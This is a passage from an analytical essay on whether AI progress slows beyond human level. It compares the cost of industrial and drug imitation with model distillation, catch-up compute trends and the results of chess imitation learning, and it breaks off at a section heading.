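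An AI system that can only copy people would slow down more than a country that can only copy the leader, because the human frontier is nearly fixed. A country with no innovation of its own still ends up growing at the leader's rate, because the leader keeps inventing things for it to adopt. Nelson and Phelps also considered a frontier that stands still, in which case the follower closes the gap completely and its growth falls to zero. People keep making discoveries, but slowly compared with the recent pace of AI, so a model that could only learn from them would nearly stop improving.

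When the frontier is fixed, a system's growth rate can fall while its yearly gain stays the same. Suppose the frontier is 100 units and g and c are still 2%. A system at 25 units gains half a unit a year from its own work and one and a half from copying. At 50 it gains one unit from each, and at 100 it gains two units, all from its own work. Its growth rate falls from 8% to 2%, but a chart of its ability is a straight line because it gains two units every year. Beyond 100, the line bends upwards. A slowdown factor calculated from growth rates therefore applies to AI only if the scale for AI also measures proportional gains, and it is unclear whether benchmark scores do.

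The line is straight only because the innovation rate, g, equals the copying rate, c. If c is 20% and g is 2%, the same system gains 15.5 units a year at a level of 25 but two units a year at 100, so its progress slows sharply on either kind of chart. Those who expect a large slowdown in AI have something like this in mind, but one cannot infer c/g for a language model from national growth figures.

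The formula also treats g as constant, which is reasonable for a country. South Korea could not copy its engineers and needed decades to raise and train the next generation. An AI developer whose system can do research at the level of a skilled person can run as many copies as it has chips for. Even if extra copies brought diminishing returns, they would raise g at about the time the copying term runs out. For the follower that starts at a quarter of the frontier, g would have to rise from 2% to 8% to fully offset the slowdown.

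The analogy is weakest when it comes to overtaking. In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, the country that innovates fastest eventually takes the lead, and every other country stays behind it permanently. Changes of leader, such as the United States passing Britain, are rare because the leader keeps advancing. The human frontier is almost stationary, so a machine with any positive g will eventually pass it. Once A is larger than T, the copying term turns negative, which wrongly implies that a chess program gets worse by being better than its teachers. The sensible correction is to set that term to zero, so that only g determines the speed of progress. National growth records contain dozens of cases of countries approaching the frontier but very few of a follower passing it, so they are poor evidence about how large g is beyond the frontier.

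## The cost of imitating an invention

National growth rates depend on schooling, investment and luck as well as copying, so they are a poor measure of what copying costs. Economists have also asked firms what it cost them to copy individual products. The firms' answers show that copying was usually cheaper than inventing but still a substantial expense.

### Forty-eight new products

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitation would cost.

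Imitation cost was everything a rival had to spend to develop and launch its own version, including applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator held a patent, the cost of inventing around it also counted, because the study covered only legal imitation. Imitation time ran from the start of the rival's applied research to the day its product went on sale.

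On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. A firm with a fixed budget could therefore copy about 1.5 products for every one it could invent, which corresponds to a slowdown factor of 1.5. This is much smaller than the factor of 200 for the calculus student.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Mansfield found that in many of these cases the innovator knew more about the field from long experience of making related products. Patents do not disclose this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it elsewhere.

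The 65% also includes spending that copying does little to reduce, such as the factory and sales force a rival needs no matter who had the idea. Suppose an innovator spends $4 million on research and $6 million on the factory and launch. A rival that spends the same $6 million but only $0.5 million on research has a cost ratio of 65%, even though it got the knowledge for an eighth of the price. According to Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, the study found that the share of spending that went to research helped explain why the ratio varied. For AI, the ratio for knowledge alone may be more relevant, but the study's averages don't separate it from the other spending.

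The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, 10% for chemicals, and 7% for electronics and machinery. But for six of the 33 products in Mansfield's breakdown, a patent at least doubled the cost. Rivals still imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Patenting two products that the innovators had kept secret would have made them cheaper to copy, because the applications would have revealed how they worked.

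### What research managers estimated

Forty-eight products from four industries are a small sample. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business and asked what it typically cost to duplicate a rival's innovation, as a percentage of the rival's research and development (R&D) spending. The table counts industries by their median answer for new products.

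| Type of new product | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or timely copying impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 |

In most industries, the estimated cost of copying a typical unpatented product was half the original R&D cost or less. For a major patented product, it was more than three quarters. Major advances were thus more expensive to copy even relative to their original R&D cost, and they took longer. Rivals usually needed one to three years to duplicate a major product, while a typical unpatented one most often took six months to a year.

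These are opinions about typical cases, whereas Mansfield's team mostly had data on actual imitations. Managers in the same industry also disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level, though nearly all the differences in copying time were. Still, makers of guided missiles and of several kinds of industrial machinery reported very high copying costs with or without patents. Levin and colleagues suggest that such products are too complex to reverse-engineer cheaply.

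In the typical industry, managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and only six to ten a typical one. They rated a firm's own independent R&D as the most effective way, on average, to learn about a rival's technology, above licensing, reverse engineering and hiring the rival's staff.

### Why copiers do research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to learn from competitors and universities. A firm that does no research has trouble using what others discover, so easy copying can encourage research. Economists had traditionally thought of R&D as producing new information, which rivals could then pick up. On that view, easy copying should discourage research, because a firm could wait for others to pay for it.

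In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the name *absorptive capacity* to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. Drawing on research into how people learn, they argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one of the experiments they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, because they already understood many of the concepts.

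Unlike a student, a firm also has to pass knowledge between people. It can appoint a "gatekeeper" to follow outside research and translate it for colleagues, but this works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the translation. Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later, because each round of learning builds on the one before.

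Firms and countries behave roughly as this theory predicts. Mansfield reports that firms with high R&D spending tend to quickly adopt technology that others developed. Countries that spend heavily on R&D in an industry are also quick to start making its new products, even those invented abroad. These patterns could partly reflect wealth or good management, which help with both research and adoption.

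Because imitation requires absorptive capacity, copying at the rate in the last section's growth formula costs money. Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* uses nearly the same formula, but there both innovation and imitation take research effort. For AI developers, part of the cost of imitation is training a model large enough to make use of human writing.

The theory is also a reason to expect a smaller slowdown at the frontier. Cohen and Levinthal argue that learning what others know and solving new problems require much the same prior knowledge, and that the two abilities develop in similar ways. If so, a learner that can absorb the best existing work already has much of what it needs to go further. However, their evidence comes from human psychology, and language models may be better at absorbing existing knowledge than at solving new problems.

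### A generic drug and a new one

Some inventions, such as conventional drugs, cost far less to copy than to develop. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated that drug companies spend about $1.4 billion for each new drug that wins approval, in 2013 dollars. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises this to about $2.6 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2009 that a generic version of a conventional drug typically costs $1 million to $5 million to develop and takes three to five years. Even at $5 million, the copy costs less than 0.4% of $1.4 billion, so the slowdown factor by cost is at least 280.

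This is partly because a conventional drug is a small molecule that a competent laboratory can identify from a tablet. Mansfield notes that without patents, rivals could often have worked out a new drug's composition and started production quickly and cheaply.

The law explains much of the rest. Since 1984, an American generic manufacturer has been able to rely on the original company's evidence that the drug is safe and effective. It mainly has to show that its version delivers the same ingredient into the bloodstream at the same rate and in the same amount, so it avoids the large clinical trials that account for much of the cost of a new drug. If regulators made it repeat those trials, the molecule would be just as easy to copy, but imitating the drug would cost far more relative to inventing it.

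Biologic drugs, which companies grow in living cells, are harder to copy because the cells and the production process affect the final product, and a rival cannot determine either from a sample. The Federal Trade Commission expected a copy of a biologic to cost $100 million to $200 million and take eight to ten years. That cost is still far less than $1.4 billion, but at least 20 times the cost of developing an ordinary generic.

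### Adoption by whole countries

Countries have often taken decades to start using an existing technology. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented. The lag was roughly four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

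Mansfield found a similar acceleration inside multinational companies. About 27% of the technologies that American firms passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries from 1960 to 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75% from 1969 to 1978. Late adopters also tend to catch up because, once they start using a new technique, they replace the old one faster than the pioneers did.

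Adoption lags start at the invention, while the imitation times in Mansfield's study start when the copier begins its research, so a lag of 45 years does not mean that copying took 45 years of work. A country with no railway in 1860 may have lacked the money, the engineers or the demand for one. A language model's developers can collect most published work soon after it appears, so the model has no comparable wait. Adoption lags are therefore poor evidence about how fast a model can learn, but they show that freely available knowledge can go unused for a long time.

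### What decides the ratio

The most obvious difference between the generic drug and the guided missile is how much the finished product reveals. The managers in the survey by Levin and colleagues rated reverse engineering clearly more useful for learning about products than about manufacturing processes. They also thought secrecy protected processes better than products. Customers can examine a product once they buy it, but a company can keep them from seeing how it is made.

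Human writing reveals some skills better than others. A published proof contains every step needed to check it, but usually not the failed approaches that led its author to the right one. A finished financial model likewise leaves out most of the judgement that went into it. Skill that people have but rarely write down is called tacit, and AI developers have a reason to pay experts to demonstrate it, as OpenAI has reportedly done with former bankers. As a task requires more tacit skill, the cost of copying rises toward the cost of inventing.

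A copier also knows that the thing can be done, whereas an inventor may spend years on an idea that turns out to be impossible. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that only about one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, and a generic manufacturer can choose from those that do. Even a copier who learns nothing else from the product knows which problem is worth the money.

The measured ratio of imitation cost to invention cost depends on whether the cost of invention includes failed projects. The estimate of $1.4 billion per new drug includes money spent on drugs that companies abandoned. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied only products that firms had introduced, and counted the cost of developing each one separately. Their 65% ratio therefore excludes what firms spent on other ideas that never reached the market.

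If an inventor spends $10 million on a successful product and a rival copies it for $6.5 million, imitation costs 65% as much as invention. But if the inventor had to start four projects to get that one success, and spent $5 million on each of the other three before abandoning them, it spent $25 million in total. Imitation then costs 26% as much as invention.

The simple ratio also leaves out some of the copiers' costs. Suppose one in five of their attempts fails after they have spent the full $6.5 million. On average, each successful copy then costs $6.5 million divided by 0.8, or about $8.1 million. Both firms may also have had to spend, say, $3 million each on earlier research to understand the field.

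| What the bills include | Inventor | Copier | Ratio | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successful product only | $10m | $6.5m | 65% | 1.5 |
| The inventor's failures as well | $25m | $6.5m | 26% | 3.8 |
| Both firms' failures | $25m | $8.1m | 33% | 3.1 |
| Both firms' failures and earlier research | $28m | $11.1m | 40% | 2.5 |

The slowdown factors assume a fixed budget and count the copy as the same amount of progress as the original. The invented numbers matter less than how much the answer changes when they change. If the inventor needed ten projects for each success instead of four, its failures alone would lower the ratio to about 12%.

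A forecast of AI progress should count failed attempts. A model at the human frontier has to work through its own dead ends, whereas below the frontier people have already explored most of them. How much work this adds depends on how long the model takes to recognise a dead end, which is usually far longer in drug development than in mathematics.

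## The cost of copying a frontier AI model

An AI developer can copy another company's model more directly than a manufacturer can copy a rival's product. In *distillation*, the developer sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Developers distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and also distil each other's. Distillation requires no new factory or sales force, so it shows the cost of copying an ability alone more clearly than industrial imitation does.

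### From question to student

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented each step of a small distillation. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and sent each one to one of Google's Gemini models. The model returned an answer and a written record of the reasoning that led to it.

They then removed failed queries and badly formatted text, followed by every question that either of two weaker models could solve, since a student has little to learn from such easy questions. From the remaining 24,496 questions they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Finally, they trained a student to predict the teacher's text word by word, as in pretraining. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, not counting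 the computing used to generate and sort the other 58,000 answers.

A full answer gives the student far more information than a mark does. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. If the student solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the mark is nearly always "wrong" and carries only about 0.08 bits on average. If the student gives each word of a teacher's 1,000-word solution a probability of one half, the solution carries 1,000 bits. Many of those bits concern wording rather than mathematics, so the student doesn't learn thousands of times faster. But it sees a correct method immediately, instead of needing about a hundred attempts to find one by itself.

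Some student models learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 60%, "so" 30% and all other words 10% between them. A written answer contains only one of these words, so the student would need many answers to work out the proportions. The full set of probabilities shows at once that two words are acceptable and nearly all the others are mistakes. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, but a rival usually has only the text.

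### Distillation against reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, offers the cleanest comparison between copying an ability and developing it. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. It then trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One learned from 800,000 examples generated with R1. The other was trained without a teacher model, through more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, programming and science problems.

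The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is a math competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a test of PhD-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
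| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled version scored higher than the RL version on every test. It closed more than three quarters of the gap between the RL version and the teacher on AIME, but less than half on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge of science.

DeepSeek doesn't report chip-hours for either version, but its training settings allow a rough comparison. The RL version generated 512 attempts at each step, or more than five million in total, each up to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The distilled version went through 800,000 existing examples two or three times, so it processed about two million. Generating text usually takes more chip time than processing finished text, because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. The RL version therefore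 probably used several times as much compute. It never reached the distilled version's scores, so the experiment gives no slowdown factor.

The cost of training a student model also excludes the cost of developing its teacher. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours creating its fine-tuning data, about 4% of the 142,000 it spent training R1 and R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason through RL alone. The 142,000 hours exclude training the base model and several methods that DeepSeek tried and abandoned. Including them would make the percentage even lower.

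The distilled version may have done better partly because its teacher, R1, was large enough to learn well from RL. R1 has 671 billion weights, and in DeepSeek's early experiments RL did little for models with 7 or 16 billion weights but a lot for larger ones. Another possible reason is that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at reasoning it could already produce, whereas distillation can add reasoning from the teacher. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) cites evidence for this view, including the finding that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem.

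Distillation doesn't always improve a model more than reinforcement learning (RL) does, however. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on a range of base models, using the same questions for both and the training settings from s1 for distillation. All but one of the models gained more from RL. The comparison didn't hold compute constant, since RL makes many attempts at each question, while the distilled models were trained on each teacher answer only once. So the result doesn't show that RL needs less compute, but it suggests that DeepSeek's distilled version owed much to the 800,000 examples and to the strength of its teacher.

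### Style and ability

Two years before R1, the best-known study of copying between language models found that copying mostly failed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT, most of which users had shared online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the imitators did no better than before training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

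Gudibande and colleagues also found that a model trained on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that an imitator could match ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks only with an enormous set of examples or a better base model.

The later successes had stronger base models and narrower aims. The student in s1 solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 before distillation and 15 afterwards, while its teacher solved 18. Muennighoff and colleagues raised the student's score to 17 by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, so that it continued. They also reported that its accuracy rose steadily with the length of its reasoning. But according to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*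 (2025), models show this pattern with or without distillation, mainly because a cap on length cuts their reasoning short. The rise from 8 to 15 is therefore the better measure of what distillation achieved, though it is imprecise because it rests on only 30 problems.

It is surprising that 1,000 examples were enough, especially since an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions correct. A student model learning facts from these solutions would presumably have picked up many errors. More likely, the base model already had most of the mathematical knowledge and learned ways of working from the examples, such as checking a result or trying a second approach. Its existing knowledge would then have the same role as a firm's absorptive capacity.

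*ReJump* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It compared distilled models with their teachers and base models on competition maths and the Game of 24, a number puzzle. The distilled models copied their teachers' style of reasoning, which made them better at solving the problems. Each solution they tried was less likely to be right than one of the base model's, but they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, so they reached the right answer more often.

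Knowledge still seems harder to transfer to a small student model. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a maths model with only 1.5 billion weights. This model scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o, but it scored 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o.

### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

Once one model reaches a given level of capability, others usually reach it with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025.

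The method combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several scores, it selects the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. Suppose that the first model to score 40 used 100 units of compute, a second needed 25 units six months later, and a third needed 5 units after a year. The compute needed for that score would have fallen 20-fold in a year. The researcher fitted a trend line at each score and combined the results. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI's overall forecast for the next year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

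Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The standard earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), was a threefold fall a year. But their data cover only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate misses gains from RL and other later training stages. In 2025 Ho and colleagues tried a method much like MIRI's and got a median of about tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

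A commenter on the MIRI estimate had similar doubts, arguing that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The commenter said their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the models were easy to match with less. When the researcher repeated the analysis without these two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

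The commenter's other points are stronger. The estimates for individual scores ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall a year, so any single figure deserves little confidence. Newer models may also do well because their developers trained them for these particular tests. And reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer a question, so training compute alone understates the compute needed for a given result. Still, the commenter agreed that threefold was too low, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

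MIRI uses the term "catch-up algorithmic progress" for a fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Frontier algorithmic progress is the extent to which better algorithms raise the highest level that a given amount of compute can reach. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly. To measure frontier progress, they would need to know how well an old algorithm would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models.

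There are good reasons for the first to be faster. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know from the start that the level is attainable. The compute figures for a distilled student also exclude the compute used to train its teacher. Excluding it is reasonable for a follower, which doesn't have to train the teacher, but it means MIRI's figure partly measures the effect of having something to copy.

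### Four months behind

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and argues that the gap is so short because data drives most AI progress. A follower can extract data by asking the leader's model questions through a public interface, but it can't extract the training settings or the small improvements to the model's design. Patel reasons that if those were the main source of progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

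On this account, much of the leaders' work goes into producing data. Patel describes companies that hire hundreds of experts for each skill, from writing securities filings to polishing Word documents, to produce examples and explain their reasoning. He regards RL as another way of producing data, in which a developer spends compute on many attempts to find the good ones. A model trained on these examples gives answers that contain some of what it learned, so a follower can train on the answers without hiring the experts or paying for the failed attempts.

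The short gap could have other causes, though. DeepSeek published its training methods as well as its weights, so followers can learn the methods by reading. Better methods also seem to matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues' threefold annual gain compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues traced 6,930-fold of it to specific changes other than better data. That would leave a factor of about three for data and everything else. However, both studies measure how well models predict text, and better data may do more for performance on practical tasks.

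Developers' accusations against each other are more direct evidence that followers copy. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method in general, but said it lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

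In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models.

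China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's books and articles without permission. American companies may also have copied Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

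The more important dispute for the cost of copying is how much the followers gained. Sixteen million exchanges are 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so they could have made a large difference. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how many of them the companies trained on, or how good their models would have been without them. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek distilled data for R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

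Anthropic's new defences may help to show whether distillation is the main reason the gap is only four months. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) describes early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is the main reason and other developers do the same, the gap should grow. It may not grow much if followers can still buy records of other customers' conversations, which Tom's Hardware reports that some already do.

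### From followers to leaders

These figures don't give a reliable slowdown factor. Dividing the catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times a year by the threefold yearly improvement in frontier algorithms gives a ratio of about 5 to 20, but the two estimates cover different years and different stages of training. More importantly, neither describes a model that has no people left to copy. The leading models of 2012 to 2023 were still learning from human work that was better than their own, so the threefold figure doesn't measure their frontier-expansion rate.

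The length of the gap between followers and leaders doesn't show whether the leaders' rate of progress is changing either. A follower that copied every leading model four months after its release would stay four months behind whether the leader was speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. A shrinking gap would be slightly more informative, but it could equally mean followers had become better at copying.

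Patel's explanation is more relevant to the leaders. If he is right that progress is driven by data, much of it from human experts, that supports the premise that AI's recent speed came largely from copying people. It doesn't show how fast leaders can improve by other means. DeepSeek concluded from its own comparison that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. That would make progress more expensive, though not necessarily slower.

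## Whether training on human work stops at human level

DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen scored below its teacher, R1, on every test. If human writing is the teacher, a language model might likewise get close to the best people and stop there. The argument for a slowdown depends on a limit like this, because its second premise is that copying produces little ability above the level of the source.

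### The case for a ceiling

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what the writer of a text put next. Suppose a model did this perfectly, and someone gave it the heading "My proof of the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem, and people who write under that heading nearly always make a mistake. A flawed proof would therefore be the better prediction, and the model would write one even if it were able to produce a correct proof.

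*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods for training machines to copy experts, describes the main aim as replicating the expert's behaviour. It lists how a mimic could outperform its expert as a common point of confusion.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the ceiling. Suppose several experts answer questions, and each is equally likely to have written any given answer in the training data. With unlimited data, a model learns to give each answer as often as the experts did on average. If three experts are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model never beats the best expert.

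The proof applies to a model that gives each answer as often as its sources did, on the kinds of questions they answered, and without search or extra attempts. Developers can change all of these conditions.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Someone who writes "3,599 = 59 × 61" can start with 59 and 61 and multiply them. A model that has read only "3,599 =" has to find the factors, which is harder, and when the factors are primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical method. Scientists who write up an experiment have seen the results, but the model has to guess them from the description of the method.

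The model also has to predict people's mistakes. To predict that a particular student will forget to carry the one, it helps to know both the right answer and the student's habits. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself.

He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human. One reviewer of the post objected that being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do it better. Another defended a narrower claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after the model reaches human ability. The narrower claim is enough to show that the training objective doesn't itself limit a model to human level. But it doesn't show that a model will learn superhuman skills, because the reward for them may be very small.

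In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, imagine an AI that has learned only from texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars for years in the late sixteenth century but never found the laws of planetary motion. Training would strengthen any part of the AI that could work out how planets move, even though Brahe couldn't.

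Suppose the journal contains 10,000 positions, and knowing the laws would make each one 10 bits easier to predict, saving 100,000 bits in total. If the journal is part of a training text of a trillion words, predicting ordinary prose better by a thousandth of a bit per word saves a billion bits, or 10,000 times as much. Most of the training signal would therefore improve the model's prose. The model might learn little astronomy unless it was very large or its developers gave it much more astronomical data.

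Even a model that had worked out the laws of planetary motion might not state them. If someone asked it what moves the planets, the best prediction would be the answer an astronomer would have given in 1601. Developers could draw out the better answer by rewarding the model for being right, but this would be reinforcement learning rather than copying.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI could learn general reasoning skills from people and then use them faster and with fewer errors. They compare this to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which considered possible moves and replies as its programmers did, but much more quickly and accurately. They concede that modern language models look "not quite there yet", but add that AI has done some new mathematics since they drafted the answer in early 2025. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, so the new mathematics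 doesn't show what training on human data can achieve alone.

### Averaging out mistakes

Chess has provided the most direct test of whether a model can surpass the people it learns from by making fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on move lists from games on the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models did not receive the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against versions of the chess program Stockfish.

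The results depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each answer with the probability it has learned. Suppose it gives a good move a probability of 40% and two blunders 30% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which raises the good move to 47%. At a temperature close to zero, the model plays the good move every time.

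At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They were stronger than every player in their training data, but only at low temperatures.

A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. The table shows two invented positions in which 35 of 100 players find the best move.

| Position | Votes for the best move | Votes for wrong moves | Chance that one player is right | Result of the vote |
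|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes differ | 35 | 5 for each of 13 moves | 35% | Right |
| Mistakes are shared | 35 | 65 for one move | 35% | Wrong |

If players' mistakes differ in 70% of positions, the vote is right 70% of the time, twice as often as a single player, but if they differ in only 20%, the vote is right 20% of the time, less often than a single player.

In the experiment, most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Avoiding a few blunders can matter a lot over a game. A player who blunders on 2% of moves has a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, and cutting the blunder rate to 0.5% raises that chance to 82%.

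The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think that its training data was not diverse enough, and they found that stronger players varied less in the moves they chose. A player rated 1000 may play like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. Another possible explanation is that a model with 50 million weights and no view of the board is too small to play much better, since the two successful models stopped at about the same level.

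The improvement therefore shrank from about 500 points to about 200 and then to nothing as the sources got stronger, roughly as the slowdown argument would predict. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

Averaging can work even when most sources are wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on what they wrote got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the true answer while the other 80 disagreed with one another.

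Real mistakes are less random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote may have done badly partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, so the vote often rejected a correct answer that was available.

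*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a similar effect among models that grade other models' answers. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.24. By a standard formula for averages, graders with that correlation are worth at most about four independent ones, however many are used. Both studies looked at agreement among models, but people also share misconceptions, and models learn from what people write.

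Averaging should help least on the hardest open problems. Few people write about them, and those who do have often had the same training and tried the same methods. If none of them has found the answer, a vote among them can't produce it.

### Combining what different people know

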